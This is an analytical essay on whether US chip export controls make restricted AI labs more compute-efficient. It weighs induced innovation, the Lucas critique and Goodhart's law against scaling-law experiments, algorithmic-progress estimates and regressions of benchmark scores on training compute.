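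Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti modeled a world in which rich countries do all the research and poorer ones copy the results without paying. The inventions suit the rich countries' mix of inputs and are less useful elsewhere. By the same reasoning, methods developed at US labs with plentiful chips may suit a Chinese lab poorly, so it would have a reason to develop its own even if copying were free.

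### Energy prices and patents

The oil crises of the 1970s offer a test of Hicks's idea. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) uses US patents from 1970 to 1994 to see whether inventors respond to the price of energy. Some responded almost at once, and the number of successful solar energy patent applications filed per year rose from 10 in 1972, before the first crisis, to 218 in 1975.

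Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, reports a long-run elasticity of 0.354 across 11 energy technologies, which means that if energy prices double and stay there, energy's share of all patents eventually rises by about 28%. More than half of the effect occurs within five years. Popp's estimates imply that about 17% of it comes in the first year and 31% in the first two. AI researchers probably work faster than energy researchers, but at the pace Popp found, most of the response to the 2022 controls would have come after the end of 2024.

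The response also faded. Patenting in most of these fields peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns, and the citation records support him, since later inventors were less likely to cite the newer energy patents. Rapid efficiency gains at a restricted lab could slow in the same way once its engineers have made the easiest savings. By contrast, *Induced Innovation in Critical Mineral Saving Technologies* (Bastianin, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2026) found that the response to mineral prices strengthened over time, especially for battery minerals and rare earths.

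Patent counts don't measure energy savings. In a separate study of 13 energy-intensive industries, Popp estimated that induced innovation accounts for about a third of the change in energy use after a price change. The rest came from firms substituting other inputs for energy. Similarly, a lab short of chips can raise its compute efficiency by adopting a method that someone else has published, even though scarcity hasn't led it to invent anything.

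Popp's research on power stations shows that the details of a rule affect what people invent. Before 1990, US rules required most new coal-fired plants to install equipment that removed 90% of their sulphur dioxide. Inventors made this equipment cheaper to run but no better at removing the gas, because firms gained nothing by exceeding 90%. After Congress replaced the requirement with tradable permits, innovation slowed, but new inventions improved the removal rate.

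Chip rules may have a similarly specific effect. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes DeepSeek's engineering as a way to offset the limited bandwidth of its H800 chips. Chips that spend less time waiting for data perform more operations per hour, which raises utilisation. But training the model may still take as many operations as before. A researcher who compares capability with training compute would then see no gain in compute efficiency, even though scarcity had led to a useful invention.

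### Scarcity and abundance at AI labs

Brookings argued in January 2025 that "scarcity fosters innovation". A lab that can buy all the chips it wants feels less pressure to use them well. Chinese labs can't rely on adding more of the best chips, so their engineers look for efficient ways to train models. Brookings adds that China will eventually make its own leading chips and will then have both plentiful compute and efficient algorithms. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) likewise describes Chinese developers adapting by using compliant chips, compute-efficient models and better software.

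Brookings made its claim about DeepSeek conditional on the company's reported training costs being accurate. Even if they are, they show only that one restricted lab became efficient, not that it would have been less efficient with more chips.

The Foundation for American Innovation replied a day later. It accepted that the controls had forced DeepSeek to look for ways to get more out of its hardware, but argued that efficiency makes compute more valuable, just as access to oil would have been worth more if Henry Ford had found a way to drive ten times as far on the same fuel. It added that nobody thinks Meta or OpenAI would be better off without 90% of their computing resources. The reply is a good argument against the idea that scarcity helps a lab overall, but a weaker one against the narrower claim that scarcity raises efficiency.

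Labs with plenty of chips also profit from saving compute, which is a better reply to the narrower claim. Suppose one lab spends $1 billion a year on compute and another spends $100 million. A method that saves 5% is worth $50 million to the larger lab and $5 million to the smaller one. If the method costs $10 million to develop, only the larger lab has a financial reason to develop it, which is an example of Acemoglu's market size effect.

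The price effect works the other way. A lab that can't buy more chips may value an extra chip-hour far above its market price, because without it the lab would have to cancel an experiment. The smaller lab has a tenth of the compute, so it has the stronger incentive only if each chip-hour is worth more than ten times as much to it. In the standard model, a tenfold cut in compute multiplies its value relative to researchers' time by 10^(1/σ). That is a hundredfold increase if σ is 0.5, which exceeds the tenfold threshold, but only about a threefold increase if σ is 2.

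This creates a tension in the case for the controls. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy organisation, told The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that efficiency and raw compute "aren't substitutes at the frontier". If research into efficient methods can't easily replace compute, σ is low. Losing chips then hurts a lab badly, as Rasser believes, but also gives it a strong reason to save compute. If σ is high, the lab loses less and has less reason to save compute.

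A lab needs the means to innovate as well as the incentive. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers must run experiments to develop and check new algorithms, so restricting compute may slow algorithmic progress. A chip shortage gives researchers a reason to find better training methods but also takes away some of the equipment they need to find them. During the energy crises, expensive oil gave engineers a similar incentive to design better furnaces but did little to stop them from testing their designs. Popp's results therefore probably overstate how well a restricted lab can respond, and a severe shortage could reduce its efficiency even if σ is low.

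Ordinary algorithmic progress is another, simpler explanation of DeepSeek's success. The Foundation for American Innovation says that algorithms have been improving at a rate equivalent to a doubling of computing power every 5 to 14 months, and that DeepSeek's gains were within what informed observers expected. But over two years, a doubling every 14 months gives a threefold gain, while a doubling every 5 months gives a 28-fold gain. That range is so wide that almost any plausible result would look like ordinary progress.

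Popp gives a reason not to project an old trend past a change in policy. Economists who studied US industry between 1958 and 1974 concluded that technological change was increasing energy use. Later studies, which included the inventions that followed the oil crises, found that technological change was reducing it. A trend in AI efficiency from before the controls could mislead in the same way.

### What each account predicts

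In the table, Goodhart's law means the adversarial variant. Ordinary progress means the gains that developers would have made without any rule.

| Account | Who changes behaviour? | Does recorded compute stay truthful? | Does efficiency rise faster at restricted labs? | Does compute still rank labs at the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas critique | Anyone whose plans depended on the old rules, including labs, suppliers and investors | Yes, though final runs may hide cuts to experiments | It may rise faster or more slowly | Perhaps, but the old slope is unreliable |
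| Goodhart's law | Labs and suppliers that gain by evading the rule | No | Only in appearance, because unrecorded compute looks like efficiency | True compute does, recorded compute may not |
| Induced innovation | Engineers at labs short of chips | Yes | Yes, if σ is below 1 and enough compute remains for experiments | Less well when labs are close together, but large differences still count |
| Ordinary progress | Nobody, in response to the rule | Yes | No, it rises at about the same rate everywhere | Yes, though each level of capability takes less compute every year |

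A reliable count of a lab's chips would show whether Goodhart's law or the Lucas critique explains a break in the relationship between compute and capability. If the old relationship fits again once the count includes smuggled and rented chips, the records were wrong, which supports Goodhart's law. If it still doesn't fit, the lab has changed how it works, which supports the Lucas critique.

Replication can separate Goodhart's law from induced innovation. An outside group could repeat a lab's published training method and count the chips itself. If it gets a similar model with the stated compute, the efficiency is real. If careful attempts keep needing several times as much, the lab probably used more compute than it reported or left something out of its description. Comparing labs can separate Goodhart's law from ordinary progress. Ordinary progress should also appear at labs with no reason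 to misreport, while misreporting should produce unexplained gains mainly at labs under controls, or a cluster of reported totals just below a legal threshold.

If restricted labs improved faster than unrestricted labs of similar quality, that would suggest induced innovation rather than ordinary progress. The evidence would be stronger if the extra savings were in whatever the rules had made scarce, such as bandwidth. A change of pace in either direction would point to the Lucas critique rather than ordinary progress if it occurred only at the affected labs, soon after a rule was announced or took effect.

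The Lucas critique and induced innovation are the hardest pair to separate, because induced innovation is one of the responses that the critique allows for. If efficiency grew more slowly at restricted labs than elsewhere, that would fit the critique and count against induced innovation. Faster growth would fit both, so the researcher would have to look at timing. A lab that changes its research plans when officials announce a rule, while it still has all the chips it needs, is responding to what it expects, as Lucas described, whereas one that waits until it runs short is responding to scarcity.

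## Experiments on scaling and algorithmic progress

Forecasting the effect of a chip restriction requires knowing which parts of the link between compute and capability come from engineering and which depend on labs' choices. Data on released models mix the two, but researchers can vary compute in an experiment while keeping the method the same.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law summarises a series of such experiments. The researcher fixes a *recipe* (the model's design, the procedure for adjusting its parameters and the source of its training text), trains models of many sizes on different amounts of text, and records each model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early results for language models in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised them in 2022. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and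 Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, write a widely used form of the law as

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and the text grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

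Suppose a lab has 10^24 FLOP for one training run. Compute is about 6ND, so a larger model must train on less text. With these constants, the best split is about 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, and the avoidable part of the loss, L − E, is 0.22. If the lab loses nine-tenths of its compute and keeps the same training recipe, the lowest avoidable loss it can reach is 0.32. Any tenfold cut raises the avoidable loss by 42%, whatever the lab expects the government to do next. This curve is probably the nearest thing to a structural relationship between compute and capability.

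However, the curve holds only for the training recipe and data it was fitted to. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments with different text and a different tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens), in which a tenfold cut in compute raises the avoidable loss by only 24%.

Labs can also act on a scaling law that is wrong. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their rule gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, while Hoffmann's constants give about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching to Hoffmann's rule at that scale makes training 3.7 times as efficient, and that the gain is larger in bigger runs. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small models in Kaplan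 and colleagues' experiments. The rule failed outside the range they had tested, so extremal Goodhart can occur without regulation.

A lab that knows the best model size for its training compute may still choose a smaller model, because running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If the lab with 10^24 FLOP trains 10 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, it gets the loss that an ideally sized model would reach with little more than half the training compute, but the smaller model needs only a quarter as much compute to run. A lab that can't buy enough chips to serve its customers might accept that trade, and an outsider who compared its training compute with its test scores would think it had become less efficient. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimate that frontier models depart from Hoffmann's rule by up to a hundredfold,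 because developers want to save compute in later training and in use.

### From loss to capability

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a common way to forecast test scores in two steps. A scaling law predicts the loss, and then an S-shaped curve, fitted to earlier models, converts the loss into accuracy on a particular test. For a hypothetical test with four options per question, the curve might be

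accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(−40 × (1.95 − L)))

With its full compute, the lab in the example reaches a loss of 1.91 and scores 87%. After the tenfold cut, its loss is about 2.0 and it scores 32%. On an easier test, with 2.2 in place of 1.95, it would score close to 100% both times. The same cut in compute could therefore sharply lower the score on one benchmark and have no visible effect on another.

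The second step is also less reliable than the first. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite studies in which accuracy levelled off while the loss kept falling, and tests on which larger models did worse than smaller ones.

Developers also improve models after pre-training. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and they can let the model reason at length before it replies, which uses more *inference compute* (the compute spent on running a model). Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though each answer costs much more. Pre-training scaling laws can't predict how a lab will divide its chips between pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference, and the lab may divide them differently when chips are scarce.

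### Where past efficiency gains came from

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods had made language models about 22,000 times as compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. If these gains came from a steady stream of inventions that work equally well at any scale, a lab with few chips could benefit as much as any other. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions responsible.

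Researchers started with a small Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and reversed its improvements one at a time, a method called ablation. After each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements had raised efficiency less than twofold. All of them combined, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, raised efficiency 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold increase, so multiplying published gains can greatly overstate progress.

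Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The avoidable loss fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the Transformer, where C is training compute, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend continued, it would need about 77 times as much at the compute levels of 2017. A Transformer without the main improvements made after 2017 had an exponent of −0.089, nearly the same as the modern one, so those improvements seem to save about the same proportion of compute at any scale.

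Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023 and estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. This is the product of gains of 352-fold from the Transformer, 3.7-fold from Hoffmann's rule and 2.6-fold from everything else they counted. The first two innovations are *scale-dependent*, meaning they save more in larger runs, and they make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. With 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period might be only 20-fold.

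The figure of 3,360 is very uncertain. Changing the difference between the two exponents by up to a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even with curves that still match the measurements at 10^16 FLOP. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that an earlier version of the study extrapolated across five orders of magnitude, and the revised version extrapolates about as far. The experiments are much better evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale than of how large that advantage is in a frontier model.

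Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, which may matter more than the model's design. Patel and Han chose a public model recipe and a public text dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. On a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold. Changing both the recipe and the data from 2019 to 2025 versions raised efficiency about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, again much less than the product of the separate gains.

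If better data explains most of the progress, scale-dependence is less of a problem for labs with few chips, because they can download the same public text and filter it as carefully as anyone. But Patel and Han warn that their models were small, and that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. They also argue that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments can't measure.

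### Scale-dependent gains at a lab with few chips

In the toy model of the Lucas critique, a tenfold cut in compute lowered effective compute tenfold if the lab's methods stayed the same. When algorithmic gains depend on scale, this holds only if we measure effective compute against the lab's own recipe. If we measure it against the LSTM, the exponents from Gundlach and colleagues imply a 24-fold fall, because 10^(0.093/0.067) is about 24. The lab would then appear 2.4 times less efficient, even though its methods had not changed. A researcher who wants to know whether scarcity made a lab more efficient should therefore use a recent recipe as the reference and compare models of similar scale.

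A lab with few chips is at a disadvantage when a new scale-dependent method arrives. Suppose one lab has ten times as much compute as another, and both adopt a method whose advantage over the old one grows with compute as fast as the Transformer's did over the LSTM. Measured by the compute the old method would need to match each lab's results, the gap between them widens from tenfold to 24-fold. Even if both labs learn of the method at the same time, the smaller one can't run it at the scale where it helps most.

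It is unclear how many current methods yield larger gains at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains that grow with scale, one estimating 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10^20. These estimates are too far apart to establish how fast the gain grows. Forethought also thinks that reinforcement learning for reasoning probably works better at larger scale, though no one has measured this cleanly. Data filtering may instead help less at larger scale, which would favour labs with fewer chips. One study Forethought cites found that filtering stops helping when compute is plentiful.

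If much of the measured improvement in algorithmic efficiency came from larger training runs, efficiency below a fixed compute limit should improve more slowly than the usual estimates imply. The limit should therefore stay effective for longer, which matters to regulators who worry that efficiency gains will weaken it each year.

### How much compute discovery takes

A restricted lab may still be able to invent better methods, if inventing them takes little compute. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation, studied this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, two models whose developers described their methods in detail. For each one, he added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced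 it and noted how much hardware the researchers had.

A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training compute, mostly because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and researchers could test them without training a whole model. The original Transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. A method for predicting several tokens at once took the most compute, 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year.

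Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under a compute cap. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100 chips. He concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries probably have enough hardware already.

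For individual experiments, the arithmetic supports him. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would need 11 days to repeat even the most compute-intensive entry. But the published figures leave out failed experiments, as Barnett acknowledges. If one idea in 20 succeeds and each failure uses as much compute as the success, the work would take more than seven months. The figures also omit much of the later testing to check that a method still helps in a large model. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI. A lab that can't run large tests could waste its main training run on a method that fails at scale, or reject one that only becomes valuable there.

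Counting innovations also gives a minor improvement the same weight as the Transformer. Of the two scale-dependent innovations that Gundlach and colleagues identified, the Transformer would have fit under the GPT-2 cap, but Hoffmann's scaling study would not have, because it used about 2,600 times as much compute.

The Lucas critique applies here too. Barnett calculates what a cap would have done to research that took place without one. He notes that researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments, abandon unpromising ones earlier and perhaps look for different kinds of innovation. The calculation overstates the harm from caps by leaving out this adaptation, but it also leaves out failures, which understates the harm. His conclusion may also hold only for a limited time, because if requirements keep growing at the same rate, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, or about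 a month on a thousand H100s, before counting any failures.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is more pessimistic about labs with few chips. It acknowledges that they may take more risks with unusual methods, since a failed training run costs a larger lab far more. But it argues that richer labs can run more experiments and attract better researchers, and notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. It also says these inventions may not have needed much compute, and the cost of the original Transformer experiments suggests that at least one didn't. The richer labs' success may therefore be due as much to the people they hired as to their chips.

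### Whether researchers can replace chips

How much a compute shortage hurts a lab's research depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between compute and researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They asked whether AI systems could accelerate AI research without more chips, but σ matters just as much for a lab under export controls.

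Whitfill and Wu assumed that the companies minimised their costs, and measured how their mix of compute and staff changed with relative prices:

ln(K / H) = constant + σ × ln(w / r)

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. This gave a σ of 2.58, which means that researchers can replace compute fairly easily.

In a second version of the model, researchers need *near-frontier experiments* rather than raw compute. The number of these experiments a lab can run is proportional to its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs, so each experiment takes more compute as models grow. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

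| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All, with a different measure of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

In the last row, σ for raw compute falls below 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements, so Whitfill and Wu overstate the similarity when they describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar to their main results. In a lab where compute and staff start with equal weight, a 90% cut in research compute would reduce total research effort to 46% of its former level if σ is 2.58, but to 29% if σ is 0.89.

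If σ is zero and the lab keeps its training runs at full size, the number of near-frontier experiments falls tenfold and research effort drops to 10%. If it also shrinks its training runs tenfold, it can run as many experiments near its own, lower frontier as before, and the second version predicts no fall in effort. A lab could therefore keep its research going by training smaller models, though it would learn less about what works at its rivals' scale.

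We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If that ratio is wrong by a constant factor, the estimate of σ is unaffected, but a ratio that changed over time could affect it. The assumption is especially damaging in the second version, because it holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments, which is the quantity that version is meant to examine. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the very close statistical fit is weak evidence for that version.

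Researchers still treat the question as open. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experimental compute as a possible bottleneck, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves a full account of compute's roles in research to future work. Whitfill and Wu's data come from a period when they could assume that people did all the research. As labs come to rely on AI systems to do research, a chip shortage will reduce the supply of researchers as well as experiments, because those systems need chips to run.

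### Stable and shifting relationships

The table sorts the relationships by what we should expect if a government cuts off a lab's supply of chips.

| Relationship | Under a chip restriction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and training compute, for a fixed recipe and data | Stable | The curve depends on the method, and a lab that keeps the method keeps the curve |
| Level of compute efficiency | Shifts | The lab can change its recipe and data, or lose the means to improve them |
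| Model size and amount of training text | Shifts | A lab short of chips for serving customers may prefer a smaller model trained for longer |
| Split between pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference | Shifts | The lab chooses the split, and scarcity changes what each use costs it |
| Loss and test scores | Shifts if the lab changes its data or later training | The same loss can go with different abilities |
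| Gains from scale-dependent methods | Unknown | The direct experiments are far smaller than frontier training runs |
| Compute needed to discover new methods | Unknown | Published figures omit failures, and restricted researchers would work differently |
| Substitution between researchers and compute (σ) | Unknown | Estimates range from near zero to well above 1 |

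## Regressions of capability on training compute

Experiments can hold a lab's methods fixed, but the models in them are far smaller than the ones governments want to regulate. A regression on released models can include the largest ones, but it has to separate the effect of compute from other differences between labs. In the most detailed regression so far, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute, but only about a third of the variation across all models.

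### What the regression estimates

The data cover 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their MMLU-Pro scores are adjusted so that random guessing earns zero. Most of the models come from a public leaderboard at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The leaderboard includes 770 entries that descend from only 211 base models, and each variant takes its training-data figure from its base model. The sample therefore contains far fewer independent training runs than models.

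A score can't go above 100%, so the regression uses log-odds, which have no upper limit:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log10(compute) + δ + ν + ε

where y is the score. The period effect, δ, is a shift shared by all models released in the same period, of which there are three. The developer effect, ν, is a shift shared by all of a developer's models. Ten major developers each have their own, and the rest fall into three groups by size. Whatever is left over for a particular model goes into ε.

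The estimate of β is 0.79. A model that scores 50% has log-odds of 0, so ten times as much compute would raise its log-odds to 0.79, which is a score of 69%.

Dividing a shift by β converts it into an equivalent amount of compute:

compute multiple = 10^(shift / β)

At the same compute, models from the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, have log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first year. That makes them 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5, times as efficient. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the shared efficiency gain is roughly 3.4-fold a year.

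Mertens and colleagues use a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory, to divide the explained variation in capability among the predictors. Some developers use much more compute than others, so the share attributed to compute depends on whether it enters the regression before or after the developer effects. Suppose compute alone explains 40% of the variation, developers alone explain 25%, and the two together explain 50%. Compute adds 40 points if it enters first and 25 if it enters second, so its Shapley share is the average, 32.5%. The developers' share is the average of 25 and 10, or 17.5%.

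In the actual data, compute explains 32% of the variation in capability, period and developer effects together explain about 21%, and 47% remains unexplained. These shares depend on the sample as well as on how strongly compute affects capability. A model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. If a rule narrowed that spread, compute's share would fall even if its coefficient, β, stayed the same.

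### How much compute explains at the frontier

The figure of 80–90% comes from splitting the log-odds of the best models in the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute's share is 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. The change between the two models is easier to interpret. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. Compute rose about 5,000-fold, or 3.7 factors of ten, which adds 3.7 × 0.79 = 2.9 to the log-odds. The 7.5-fold shared efficiency gain adds only 0.7.

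| Source of change | Change in log-odds | Llama 2 70B's score with this change alone |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 | 89% |
| Shared efficiency gains | +0.7 | 47% |
| OpenAI's developer effect compared with Meta's | +0.3 | 37% |
| Model-specific effects | −1.3 | 11% |

On these numbers, compute accounts for more than the whole improvement. But OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute, and for such models the regression relies on guesses from the website LifeArchitect.ai. If the guess for GPT-4.5 is ten times too high, compute's contribution drops from 2.9 to 2.1 and the model-specific effect shrinks from −1.3 to −0.5. The large negative effect may mean GPT-4.5 was inefficient, but an overestimate of its compute would produce the same result.

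As a check, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models that depend on these guesses. The best remaining model is DeepSeek-V3, listed at 10^25.8 FLOP, and compute contributes 1.5 to its advantage over Llama 2 70B. The two models' scores differ by 1.8, but the published table gives the total difference as 2.5, and the components in the table add up to 1.2.

The compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 also looks wrong. The model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The listed figure matches the 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP that the 6ND formula gives with total parameters, but the formula requires active parameters, which give 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is only about four times Llama 2 70B's compute, and with the same β the difference contributes about 0.5 rather than 1.5. The 0.5 is rough because correcting the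 data would also change β, but it gives little support to the claim that compute dominates at the frontier.

The estimate of β also depends on which models are in the regression. Among 122 models from major developers, β is 1.10 for the half with less training compute and 0.47 for the half with more. With a β of 0.47, the 5,000-fold increase in compute accounts for a gain of 1.7, about two-thirds of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The estimated shared efficiency gain for the higher-compute half is 51-fold instead of 7.5-fold. Small changes in β have large effects because β is in the exponent, so halving it squares the compute multiple.

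Compute is still the largest single contributor in this version if the guess for GPT-4.5 is roughly right. The data therefore favour the claim that compute predicts the frontier, but they don't establish a share as precise as 80–90%.

### Whether scarcity produces the most efficient labs

The developer effects rank labs by compute efficiency. Each multiple in the table compares a developer with the group of small developers. Mertens and colleagues report the figures for DeepSeek and Microsoft, and the others follow from their coefficients.

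| Developer | Country | Efficiency multiple | Statistically distinguishable from small developers (5% level)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | United States | 61 | Yes |
| Microsoft | United States | 60.5 | Yes |
| 01.AI | China | 23 | Yes |
| xAI | United States | 13 | No |
| OpenAI | United States | 10 | No |
| Anthropic | United States | 9 | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | 7 | Yes |
| Google | United States | 6 | Yes |
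| Meta | United States | 5 | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 2.3 | No |

The top two companies are the one that designs the chips and one of its largest customers, and DeepSeek is last. If a shortage of chips produced the most efficient labs, we would expect the Chinese companies to be near the top.

However, the ranking is poor evidence against the scarcity argument too. DeepSeek's position may be partly due to the parameter count. If the data overstate the compute of every DeepSeek model as much as they seem to for V3, the correct multiple would be about 41 instead of 2.3. DeepSeek's older dense models don't have this problem, so the true figure is probably between the two.

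The compute figures for some models at the top look too low. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by pruning a larger model and then retraining the result by distillation. The regression uses 10^21.4 FLOP for Minitron, which leaves out the training of the larger model. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that other models had generated. Mertens and colleagues deliberately count such help as part of a developer's "secret sauce", so a high multiple may reflect compute used on other models.

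The order of developers also changes with model size. Across the full sample, DeepSeek is about half as efficient as Meta. In the regression on the major developers' larger models, it is about seven times as efficient as Meta, roughly level with Google, and a quarter as efficient as OpenAI. A single average for each developer also can't show whether a lab became more efficient after losing access to chips, which is what the scarcity argument is about.

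### How fast efficiency improves

To tell whether a restricted lab has improved unusually fast, a researcher needs to know how fast everyone else is improving. Published estimates of that rate range from less than twofold to about 60-fold a year.

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used more than 200 evaluations, from 2012 to 2023, of how well models predicted two standard collections of text, and fitted scaling laws that allow for better methods over time. They estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, so compute efficiency rose about 2.8-fold a year. The preprint gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The published version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to an annual gain of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

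Even if 2.8 is right on average, it may be too high for a lab whose compute has stopped growing, because the most valuable new methods that Gundlach and colleagues identified save more in larger runs.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extends the measurement to recent models by combining 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and assuming that

C = k × ln(compute) + b

The slope, k, measures how much a model gains from extra compute, and b measures the quality of its methods. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within a family, because models in a family share a training recipe. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives an efficiency gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold a year.

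Here too, a small change in the slope makes a large difference. The original Llama family gives a fivefold annual gain, Llama 2 fourfold, and Llama 3.1 twentyfold, and the confidence intervals run from 1 to 50. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

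Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) uses a more direct method. For each of a series of capability levels on an index of ten benchmarks, it fits a line through the training compute of the first model to reach that level and of each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year across levels, and by a weighted average of 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title. Scher expected a slower decline of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

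One critic objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B caused these high rates. Many people in the field believe that their developers, xAI and Meta, used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If an inefficient model is the first to reach a level of capability, the next lab can match it with far less compute without discovering anything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, matched Grok 3 about a week later and is estimated to have used much less compute. The critic wanted separate rates for catching up with models like these and for catching up with the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

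Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Three capability levels that had never included either model showed gains of 16- to 26-fold. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause. But the weighted average is still fragile, since it falls to about 25 without the one level at which Grok 3 set the first record.

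The critic had other reasons to think the rates too high. Developers may tune later models to the benchmarks, and test questions may leak into the training data. Newer models also reason at length before answering, which raises their scores but uses inference compute that the analysis doesn't count. The critic still agreed that threefold a year is too low an estimate for the rate of catching up. For the next year, Scher predicted that the compute needed for one capability level would fall 20-fold, and the critic predicted about 13-fold.

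At the low end, *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* puts the gain at about 1.6-fold a year when training data and model size are fixed. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pooled four earlier estimates, giving half the weight to one based on the falling price of running open models, and arrived at about 2.5-fold.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Time for the compute required to fall tenfold |
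|---|---|---|---|
| *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* | Training with data and model size fixed | 1.6-fold | 59 months |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Weighted average of four estimates | 2.5-fold | 30 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 27 months |
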